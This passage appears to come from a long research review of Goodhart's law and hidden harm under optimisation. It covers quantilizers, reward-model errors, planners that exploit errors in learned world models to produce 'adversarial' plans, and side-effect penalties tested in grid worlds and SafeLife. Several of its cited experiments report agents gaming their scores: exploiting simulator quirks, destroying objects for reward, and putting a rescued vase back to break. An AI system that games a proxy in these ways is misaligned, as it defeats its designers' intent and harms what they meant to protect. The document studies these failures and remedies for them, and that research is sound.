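The worked example is not jointly normal, although it is built only from two normal curves. In the case where harmful plans score two standard deviations higher, if each harm lowers a plan's value by 10 on the same scale as the score, a random plan is worth −0.08 on average. Plans from the top 10 per cent are worth about 1.1, those from the top 1 per cent about −0.3, and those from the top 0.1 per cent about −3.4. Stricter selection helps at first and then does worse than a random draw, even though there are no heavy tails. In the limit the value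 rises again, because the scores eventually outgrow the damage. But the planner would have to choose from about the top one in $10^{21}$ plans to get back to a value of 1.1, so results about the limit can be correct without applying to any real search.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and errors tend to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. With the scale of the errors set to 1, a bar of 10 leaves an expected goal of about one hundredth if the errors have a heavier tail and one thousandth if they have a lighter one. The lighter tail gives the lower figure because when huge errors are less common in general, one that does occur is stronger evidence that the plan was very bad. This is the reverse of the independent case, where heavier tails are the danger, and it suggests that how errors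 depend on the goal matters more than how heavy their tails are.

### Choosing at random from the top

One response is to select less strongly for score. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015) defines this exactly. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans people would be likely to choose. It ranks them by score, takes the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability in the base distribution. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

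The guarantee follows from one observation. A quantilizer never makes a plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

$$\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm in the base distribution}.$$

Choosing from the top 10 per cent can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. The bound covers both the size of the damage and its frequency, and it holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or why it occurs. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score while keeping every plan's probability within the same multiple of its base probability.

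In the worked example, the bound on the harm rate for the top 10 per cent is 10 per cent, and the actual rate in the worst row is 7.5 per cent. For the top 1 per cent the bound is 100 per cent, which gives no protection. If the base rate were one in a million, that bound would be one in 10,000. The method is therefore useful when the harm is very rare among ordinary plans and the planner needs to be only somewhat better than ordinary. If the harm turns out to be incidental, the quantilizer has given up some performance to prevent an increase in harm that would not have happened anyway.

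*When to use quantilization* sets out the assumptions in more detail. The designers may leave some failures out of the score, but they must not commit those failures often themselves, or the base distribution will be full of them. Hidden effects must be mostly bad, with few hidden benefits to lose. Some fairly common plans must be clearly better than average, since otherwise plain imitation does as well. If the possible damage has a small enough known limit, the planner might as well take the top-scoring plan. The post adds that a maximiser penalised for choosing improbable plans gets no comparable guarantee, because it still tends to settle on a single plan, which might be the one with the hidden loss.

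*Another view of quantilizers* reaches the same design by starting from the optimizer's curse. Suppose you know only that a score doesn't overrate plans by much on average over the base distribution. All of the overrating could still fall on one improbable plan, which a maximiser would find. If an opponent placed the errors as damagingly as this condition allows, the best response would be a quantilizer. Real errors aren't placed by an opponent, so this worst-case guarantee doesn't predict how often the worst case occurs.

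The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. A planner that picks from the top tenth of actions ten times in a row can make a particular sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for similar reasons, and that much depends on how designers choose the base distribution.

Ordinary planners often have a similar limit without anyone intending it. A planner that draws $n$ plans at random and keeps the best can choose a harmful one only if at least one of the $n$ is harmful, so its relative risk is at most $n$. This limit is useful when $n$ is ten but guarantees little when $n$ is ten million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a more general result for language models. Under a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the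 best of $n$ answers avoids the severe form of Goodhart's law that can occur when developers train a model on the same reward with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour.

### Errors that selection never reaches

An error in the score matters only if it moves some outputs up the ranking and the search can find them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest harmless case, a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, which leaves the ranking correct. Wahi also points out that an optimizer can exploit a defect in its scorer without understanding it, just as the marble filter passes red marbles without responding to colour.

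Wahi's worked example has five possible outputs, with true rewards between 0 and 0.9, and two faulty scores. The first score overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. When a selector keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ draws under this score, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight draws, then falls towards 0.10 as the selector chooses one of the rare outputs more and more often. The second score overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of what the system produces, so selection lowers the average true reward from the start. A more restricted method, which can shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60 with the first score and 0.04 with the second. Staying close to the system's ordinary behaviour therefore protects against errors in scoring rare outputs but not common ones.

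Wahi reports a real case in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by using vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The system's job was to identify defects, and it got neither better nor worse at this. The score was badly inflated, but the inflation did no damage on its own.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mistaken reward can even improve training. It analyses policy gradient, the standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, which makes outputs more likely when their reward is above the current average. Two kinds of error are nearly harmless. If an output's mistaken reward is below the starting average, training generally doesn't favour it, so how far below makes little difference (unless the output was actually the best one). And if an output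 is initially very improbable, a wrong reward for it hardly affects the result, because its influence on each training step is proportional to its probability.

The helpful errors are in the rewards for mediocre outputs. In one experiment, the best output earns 1, a mediocre but more probable one earns 0.8, and all the others earn −1. Training on these correct rewards first concentrates on the mediocre output and stalls there. If the reward for the mediocre output is wrongly set to −1, training goes straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay this error avoids can be arbitrarily long. They found something similar when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, rewarding partial success could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both.

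The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also used their categories to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually improved the prediction, but its correlation with the actual results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The categories are real, but nobody can yet sort a given reward model's errors into them with much confidence.

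The result about improbable outputs is the most useful one for understanding hidden harm. A rare harmful plan with an inflated score may never affect a system that learns gradually from its own typical behaviour, but it may come first in a search that examines every plan, even if both use the same scores. The longer the system trains, the more improbable an output has to be to stay irrelevant.

### What the equations take as given

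All of these results assume a joint distribution of score and harm and work out how selection changes it. They don't establish which distribution applies to a real system, such as a factory scheduler or a coding agent. In the worked example, changing one number from +2 to −2 lowers the harm rate in the top 1 per cent from about one in three to one in 130,000. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how heavy the tails of real measures are. Tail heaviness may vary even within one system, because *Best-of-Tails* (2026) finds that the tail of a language model's reward, which governs how risky strong selection is, varies from prompt to prompt.

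Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They give three reasons, which are that training always leaves some gap between what developers intend and what they get, that this gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The third is a good reason for caution, but the second needs more support than the theorems provide. The strong outcome also requires particular conditions, such as errors that are largest for the worst plans, and proving that it can happen under one set of assumptions doesn't show that it is more likely than what happens under another.

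*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, a capable enough maximiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also shows that, however little information is available, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. These results fit the worked example, where the top 10 per cent did better than a random draw and the top 0.1 per cent much worse. They don't establish the point at which further optimisation starts to make outcomes worse for any particular planner.

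In a random sample of 10,000 plans with a base rate of 1 per cent, about 100 would be harmful, enough to show clearly whether harmful plans score on average two standard deviations above the rest or two below. The spread of their scores would also help to reveal a case like the last row of the table. But somebody would have to recognise the hidden harm in each of those plans. The sample would also contain only about ten plans from the top 0.1 per cent, and a planner that searches millions of plans chooses from much further up. Evidence about plans that score this high has to come from running planners and looking at what they choose, as researchers did when they let a search run longer and saw its results get worse.

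## What planners do with the errors of a learned world model

Whether a longer search makes results worse depends partly on how the search scores its candidates. Many planners score each plan in a world model instead of trying it out. A plan that the model wrongly predicts will succeed ranks as high as one that would succeed, so the model's errors can raise a plan's score, but a real effect that the model leaves out cannot. Other searches try each candidate in the real world and measure the result, so any real effect that improves the measurement can raise a candidate's score, even if nobody knows about the effect. If an AI agent plans inside a model and later learns from real results, its plans can score well for either reason.

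### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary search to configure a 100-cell corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell could act as a simple logic gate, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. This is hard without a clock, because a cell reacts within a few nanoseconds and each cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times longer.

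The search kept a population of 50 configurations. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The better configurations supplied most of the next generation, with some mixing and mutation. After about 4,100 generations the circuit worked without visible fault.

Thompson then held cells at constant values and found that only 32 mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, and may have affected it through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The unconnected cells make no difference in the digital description of the chip, so their behaviour is a sub-state. If the search had scored circuits in a simulator built on that description, it would not have favoured configurations that used those cells.

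The hidden effect was useful and harmed nobody, but the circuit had adapted to the conditions of the experiment. It worked over the temperature range of about 10°C during the run and made mistakes when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

A score can be wrong even when it is measured in the real world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a similar search to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The winning circuit was a radio receiver. It amplified signals from nearby computers that were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a high score. The high score depended on both a real effect that nobody had planned for and a fault in the measurement.

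### Early cases of exploited models

The best-known early case of a search scored inside a model comes from a video game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to survive as long as possible. They trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, and it could even make fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

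The remedy was to make the imitation more random, so that the agent could rely less on its quirks. With the best level of randomness, the agent survived for 918 time steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. With almost no randomness, it survived for 2,086 steps in the imitation, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps that random play lasts.

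The low-randomness result probably isn't exploitation, though it looks like the most extreme case of it. The imitation's monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so nearly every way of playing got a top score and the search had almost no basis for choosing among them. It ended up with an agent about as good as a random one, as expected on the incidental view when an error affects all plans alike. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence for selection because only particular movements made them vanish. The imitation also got the number of monsters wrong, but the agent still did well in the real game.

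*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning with a learned model as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture until the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. A planner similarly changes its actions until the model predicts success.

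One example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour, using a model trained on records of an ordinary controller. Its plan moved the valves abruptly, the outcome differed widely from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded the 300 kPa safety limit.

The problem did not appear in every task. In balancing a pole on a cart, the model was soon good enough that planners found nothing to exploit. Planners clearly exploited the model when the task was to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, which involves controlling more joints at once. The effect was strongest for planners that follow gradients, which calculate which small change to each action most improves the predicted score. Boney and colleagues reduced this exploitation by penalising plans unlike those in the training data, which raised a sampling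 planner's average return on the cheetah from about 11,000 to 13,000.

### Plans that get worse as the search goes on

These cases show that exploitation happens, but not how often a search finds a working plan and then gives it up for a worse one. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures this on publicly released world models. Given an image of the present and a block of five actions, these models predict a numerical summary of the next image. The planner receives an image of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final summary is as close as possible to the summary of the goal image. The remaining distance is the predicted cost.

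Tian and colleagues' main planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions and has the model predict where each one leads. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, fits a new probability distribution to them, and draws the next 300 sequences from it. After 30 iterations, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. The researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting position.

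In a task called Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Across 148 problems, the planner's success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the model's predictions for its plans kept improving throughout. In one problem, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

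That plan was adversarial. To calculate a planner's *adversarial rate*, we take the problems it solved at any iteration and find the share that its final plan failed to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52 per cent. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, with both counts in brackets. MPPI is another widely used planner that samples many action sequences.

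| Task | World model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
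| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Seven combinations have rates of 14 per cent or more, and six have rates of 8 per cent or less. The rate counts losses but not gains, so it overstates the net effect of searching longer. On Cube, where a robot arm must move a cube, CEM failed on 25 problems it had solved earlier but also solved new ones, so its success rate on the 200 problems fell only from 68 to 64 per cent.

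Some of the losses may also be luck. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, ran an unchanged planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks. The runs solved 68, 80 and 68 per cent of the tasks, and 92 per cent were solved by at least one run. A planner whose results vary that much will fail on some problems it solved before, even if it doesn't exploit the model's errors. Luck can't easily explain the steady decline on Wall, but it could account for much of a loss rate of 6 or 8 per cent.

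Tian and colleagues also measured how selection changes during the search. They carried out 50 of the candidate plans from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10 on Wall, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at iteration 20 only 44 per cent did. By then the remaining candidates differed more in the model's error than in their true cost, which is the optimizer's curse within a single search.

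### Telling the bad plans from the good ones

The obvious remedy is to detect and reject adversarial plans. Tian and colleagues tested several scores that a planner could calculate from the model's prediction. They measured how often each score rated a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted ending to the nearest training example got 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other scores reached 0.63.

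These scores fail because the search has already picked plans whose predicted endings look like success. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending at least as close to the training data as a real picture would be. A verifier that relied on the same predictions would have the same problem.

Restricting the planner's actions helps only sometimes. On Wall, some of the bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and limiting actions to the range in that data cut the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, nearly all the actions were already within that range, and the rate stayed at 16 per cent. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

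The repair that worked checks whether a plan's actions are consistent with the states the model predicts for them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on recorded experience to infer the actions that lead from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states. If the model predicts a short movement from actions meant to produce a long one, the inferred actions won't match the planned ones.

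The network can recover only the sum of each block of five actions. A step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as a step right followed by a step left, so the order can't be determined from the two states. In TwoRoom, another navigation task, a network could recover the sums almost perfectly, but its predictions of individual actions were no better than always predicting the average.

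The mismatch $r(a)$ for a plan $a$ then counts against it. If $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost, the planner minimises

$$\hat c(a)+\lambda\,r(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model prefers an adversarial plan to a good one. The penalty reverses the preference if

$$\lambda\,[\,r(a_{\text{bad}})-r(a_{\text{good}})\,]\;>\;\hat c(a_{\text{good}})-\hat c(a_{\text{bad}}).$$

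So the check only has to penalise bad plans more than good ones by enough to cancel the model's error in their favour, even if it can't identify bad plans reliably. On Wall, it raised CEM's success from 39 to 76 per cent and lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 per cent. It added at most about 3 per cent to planning time on the tasks where this was measured. For MPPI with the JEPA-WM model, success on Wall rose from 56 to 94 per cent. The check did not significantly help planners with low adversarial rates, and in one of those cases success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

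### What the experiments say about the dispute

The results support part of the selection view. With the model, task and goal unchanged, more search turned working plans into failing ones, which the model scored higher. The model's average accuracy did not indicate that this would happen.

A short argument explains why it can't. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, write $\hat D(u)$ for a plan's predicted cost, $D(u)$ for its true cost, $\hat u$ for the plan that the planner picks and $u^\star$ for the best one available. If no prediction is off by more than $g$, then the picked plan's true cost is at most $\hat D(\hat u)+g$. Since the planner picked it, $\hat D(\hat u)$ is no higher than $\hat D(u^\star)$, which in turn is at most $D(u^\star)+g$. Therefore

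$$D(\hat u)-D(u^\star)\le 2g.$$

The bound depends on the largest error among all the plans considered, and an average over the training data doesn't measure errors outside that data. The direction of the error also matters, because the planner may choose a bad plan if the model makes it look good, but making a bad plan look even worse does no damage. In the experiments, the usual measure of prediction error was almost unrelated to how often planners succeeded.

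But much in these experiments also supports the view that the damage is incidental. The worst results come from Wall, where mislabelled training data caused much of the trouble. In the images from the DINO-WM training data, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far actions move the agent. When Tian and colleagues retrained it on corrected labels, CEM's success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent and its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent.

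Both sides can cite this result. Correcting the faulty Wall labels, a bookkeeping mistake, removed most of the problem without any change to the search. But the model's usual accuracy figures hadn't revealed the mistake, and the search readily found plans that exploited it. Faulty Wall labels also can't explain the rates of 47 per cent on Reacher and 16 per cent on Cube.

The kind of planner also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared planners on PointMaze, one of the two combinations where Tian and colleagues found no adversarial plans. A gradient-based planner reached a low predicted cost but failed in the simulator, while CEM showed almost no gap between prediction and result. Training the model on small changes to its inputs, chosen to increase its errors, made gradient-based planning much more reliable.

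A planner's predictions can become far too optimistic without its plans getting worse. Liu and colleagues tracked a gradient planner over 90 steps in a simulated maze. The true distance from the target went from 25.3 to 23.0, then 22.8 and 23.4 (in the model's own units), while the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled. The extra search mostly wasted time. In a related test, the model overrated optimized plans by 17.4 on average and recorded action sequences by only 1.9, but the optimized plans it picked ended closer to the target than the recorded sequences, at 24.3 against 30.1.

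In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards. The learned model accounted for safety by estimating the distance to the nearest hazard. A planner that repeatedly improved a sampled plan inside the model had somewhat fewer real violations than planners that drew 128 times as many samples. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the additional optimization made the robot less safe.

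Not every failed plan exploits a bad prediction. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces some failures to the planner's measure of distance. Beyond a certain range, moving away from the goal could lower the measured distance even though the predictions were good, and better predictions can't correct that error. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaced the learned model with perfect predictions in TwoRoom and found that success fell slightly.

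### From a missed goal to damage elsewhere

The adversarial plans in these experiments failed at their own task. The agent stopped on the wrong side of a wall, or the arm dropped the cube in the wrong place. Nobody measured damage to anything else, and the simulators contained little that a plan could damage. These results extend to hidden harm only if the plans that the model overrates also damage things outside the goal more often than other plans do.

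One way this could happen is through failure itself. A robot that ends up somewhere unexpected may knock something over there. The Wall results allow a rough estimate of how much this would matter. Between iterations 11 and 30, the share of failing plans rose from 44 to 61 per cent. If only failing plans did damage, and each was as likely to do it as any other, the frequency of damage would rise by a factor of

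$$\frac{0.61}{0.44}\approx 1.4.$$

The factor would be smaller if successful plans also did some damage, though less often than failing ones. The increase is real but modest, and the effect is unusually strong on this task. The estimate would be too low if late failures were more destructive than early ones, which is possible because some of the bad plans on Wall used oversized actions.

Replanning would prevent some of this damage, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn round, but it wouldn't help if the first plan had already broken something. When the agent could look at the result and plan again, CEM solved 88 per cent of the Wall problems with its second plan, although the benchmark also stopped each search after 10 iterations, before the decline.

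The link could also come from unfamiliarity, if the actions whose effects a model predicts badly are also the ones that cause damage. The reactor example suggests this may happen, because the abrupt valve movements that led to wrong predictions of production also raised the pressure. But pressure was one of the variables the model predicted, and it had a stated limit. The damage would count as hidden only if the model left out pressure altogether.

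Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied how limited temperature information affects a robot's safety system. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the system, trained inside a world model, had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. It did so in all 20 trials when the world model learned from colour and infrared images, but failed 85 per cent of the time when the model learned from colour images alone, which reveal little about temperature.

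This shows that leaving out a variable can be dangerous, but not that search selects for the danger. The robot ordinarily left the pan where it was, so the wax would overheat unless something prevented it. The harm was common and unrelated to a high score.

A planner can also do hidden damage without exploiting any error about its goal. Suppose the reactor's model predicts production perfectly but omits pressure, and the fastest way to raise production also raises the pressure. The plan then meets its target as predicted, so it would count as a success and would not raise the adversarial rate, which includes only plans that miss their goal. Detecting this kind of damage requires measuring pressure separately, and testing whether search favours it requires comparing plans in which the damage helps achieve the goal with plans in which it doesn't.

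## Experiments in which the hidden harm earned the agent nothing

One way to test whether damage helps a planner is to forbid the damage and measure how much score the planner loses. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to another room gains nothing from the breakage if it could have arrived just as soon without it, but saves a lot of time if going around the vase would have doubled the journey.

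Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, turn this into an algorithm. It finds the best expected score for the task, $V^*$, then removes every action that causes the harm and finds the best expected score again, $\hat V$. The cost of avoidance is

$$\delta=|V^*-\hat V|.$$

This is the smallest slack (permitted loss on the main task) that lets the planner avoid the harm altogether. If no plan can do the task without the harm, the algorithm returns infinity.

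If ruling out harmful plans lowers a planner's best score, that doesn't prove that the score favours the harm. Removing options can never raise a perfect planner's best score, so when the best plan happens to be harmful, replacing it usually lowers the score. A small drop is ambiguous too. Suppose a planner picks the top-scoring of a million plans, one in 100 of them harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless plans each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.

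| Average advantage of harmful plans | How often the top plan is harmful | Average cost of avoiding the harm when it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.2 |
| 1 standard deviation | Nearly half the time | 0.3 |
| 2 standard deviations | About 99% | 1.0 |

If avoiding the damage lowered the planner's score by 1.0, that would be good evidence that the damage was helping. When harmful plans score one standard deviation higher, the planner chooses them at nearly 50 times the base rate, but avoiding them lowers its score barely more than avoiding unrelated harm does. This is because harmless plans are so numerous that one of them almost matches the best harmful plan. A small loss therefore shows that the planner could easily do without the damage, and that a modest penalty would remove most of it. To learn whether the search favours the damage, we also need to know how often a planner with no penalty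 causes it.

### Sushi, boxes and vases

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports both numbers for several small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. In another, a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer path leaves it where it can still be moved. The agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one for each move.

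Krakovna and colleagues rate behaviour from 0 (the agent does the damage) to 1 (it does the task safely). With no penalty for side effects, the agent scored 0.8 in the restaurant, where damage made no difference to the reward and the agent mostly avoided it by luck. It scored 0 with the box, doing the damage every time because that saved a few points out of 50. The agent could have avoided damage in both worlds while losing little or no reward, but only the restaurant result fits the incidental view that planners merely fail to avoid harm.

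Their penalty compares the agent's situation $s$ with the situation $s'$ that would have arisen if it had done nothing. If $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to some state $x$ of the world, the penalty is the average loss of access:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state with the box elsewhere, so the penalty is high. Agents trained with this penalty took the longer path. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to $s'$, failed because pushing the box in either direction leaves the agent on the far side of it, so both paths received the maximum penalty.

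Some versions of the penalty led the agent to cause damage. When Krakovna and colleagues penalized differences from the restaurant's starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, and the agent's rating fell from 0.8 to 0. In a third world, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it off to be broken. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With a penalty for differences from what would have happened if it had never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. This damage had earned the agent nothing before, but the penalty made it raise the agent's total score, so $\Delta$ became positive.

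### Damage and reward in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried a related penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or, in one task, for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, but the agent can easily destroy them while doing its task. The damage score compares the green cells at the end of a round with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

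One agent learned from the task reward alone, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Another used PPO with a penalty that doesn't require a list of things to protect. To set up the penalty, a network learns during random exploration to compress each view of the game into a single number, which serves as a second, arbitrary reward. The agent then loses points whenever an action, compared with standing still, changes how much of this second reward it could go on to collect.

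| Task | Damage with the penalty, as a share of damage without it | Effect on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |

In three of the four tasks, the penalised agent avoided a quarter or more of the damage without losing any reward. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the damage helped the other agent to score.

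Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to speed up learning. They accept that a perfect player might have to give up some reward to protect the green cells, so damage doesn't necessarily lower the best achievable score. On the easiest building task, a different learning method with no penalty eventually earned more than the penalised agent. The size of the benefit also varied. In a second set of runs on that task, the penalised agent earned 98 per cent of the plain agent's reward and did just over half as much damage. Much stronger penalties stopped the agent from moving at all.

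### The price of a clean route

Saisubramanian and colleagues gave their planners complete models of simple tasks on 15-by-15 grids, so they could calculate directly how much avoiding harm added to the cost of a task. In one task, a robot pushes a box to its destination as quickly as possible and dirties any rug it crosses. In the other, a car has a cost of 1 for each fast move and 2 for each slow one, and splashes water if it drives through a puddle fast. Where the harm was avoidable, avoiding it typically required allowing the expected cost of the task to rise by no more than 15 per cent. When Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed only part of that increase, the planners tended to do more damage, and the cost of the task changed very little.

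Avoiding the harm takes time in both tasks, but for different reasons. Moving fast raises the score and also causes splashing, whereas a rug lies on the shortest route only by chance. If 5 per cent of squares hold rugs, placed at random, a 20-square route crosses at least one rug 64 per cent of the time and a 30-square route 79 per cent of the time. A planner that prefers short routes will therefore dirty fewer rugs on average than one that wanders, though it still loses time when it has to go around a rug.

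These planners learned about the harm from feedback, and they got worse at learning what to avoid when Saisubramanian and colleagues left the floor surface out of the robot's description of the world, and puddles and pedestrians out of the car's. The robot's description then treated a bare floor and a rug as the same state, so the dirty rug was a hidden harm in the strict sense. The fact that a clean route would sacrifice little task performance does little to help a planner that can't tell which routes are clean.

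A third approach is to choose, from all the plans that reach the goal, one that changes little else. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe planners they built with a colleague to do this. One minimises the number of facts about the world that a plan changes. Others choose plans that leave other creatures still able to reach as many of their goals as possible. In their example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the trail blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can clean a few squares and still reach the factory, leaving the animals freer to move.

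Avoiding harm cannot lower the agent's score here, because any plan that reaches the destination fully satisfies the goal. If the score counted time, cleaning would lower it. The method also depends on the researchers having written oil into the model by hand. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope that models learned from data will be detailed enough to represent harms that nobody mentioned in the goal.

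### Vases and omelettes

Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase, which an agent can avoid by taking slightly longer to walk around it, with breaking eggs, which it must do to make an omelette. Most experiments on side effects use cases like the vase, because researchers can't test whether an agent will avoid damage unless it has a way to do so.

The small loss of performance from avoiding harm in these experiments is limited evidence against the selection view. People who hold that view can accept that agents lose little by avoiding harm where there is plenty of room. They doubt that large projects in a crowded world leave a harmless route of similar quality, and a researcher who builds such a route into the test has assumed the point in dispute.

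SafeLife is a partial exception, because a program generates its layouts at random. The building task with more green cells was the only one in which the penalised agent earned less reward than the plain agent, and its rounds averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the plain agent. This fits the idea that crowding makes harm harder to avoid. However, Turner and colleagues had tuned their settings only on the version with fewer green cells, so poor tuning may explain some of the difference. In the extreme case, where rugs cover the whole floor, no route avoids them, however long.

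### Errors that change from run to run

Repeating a task also helps show whether success depends on damage. If an agent completes the task in all 30 runs but deletes a stray file in three of them, it evidently didn't need to delete the file. *The Hot Mess of AI* used this kind of repetition and found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. For software repairs, they recorded which of the program's tests passed after each attempt.

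Attempts at the same repair that took more actions than usual were less consistent than shorter ones, though their average scores were similar. Model size had a mixed effect. RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions.

Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistent part of the error in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the consistent part. Averaging works for exam questions but not for most accidents, since an agent that has deleted a file can't undo the deletion by averaging that run with the ones in which it kept the file.

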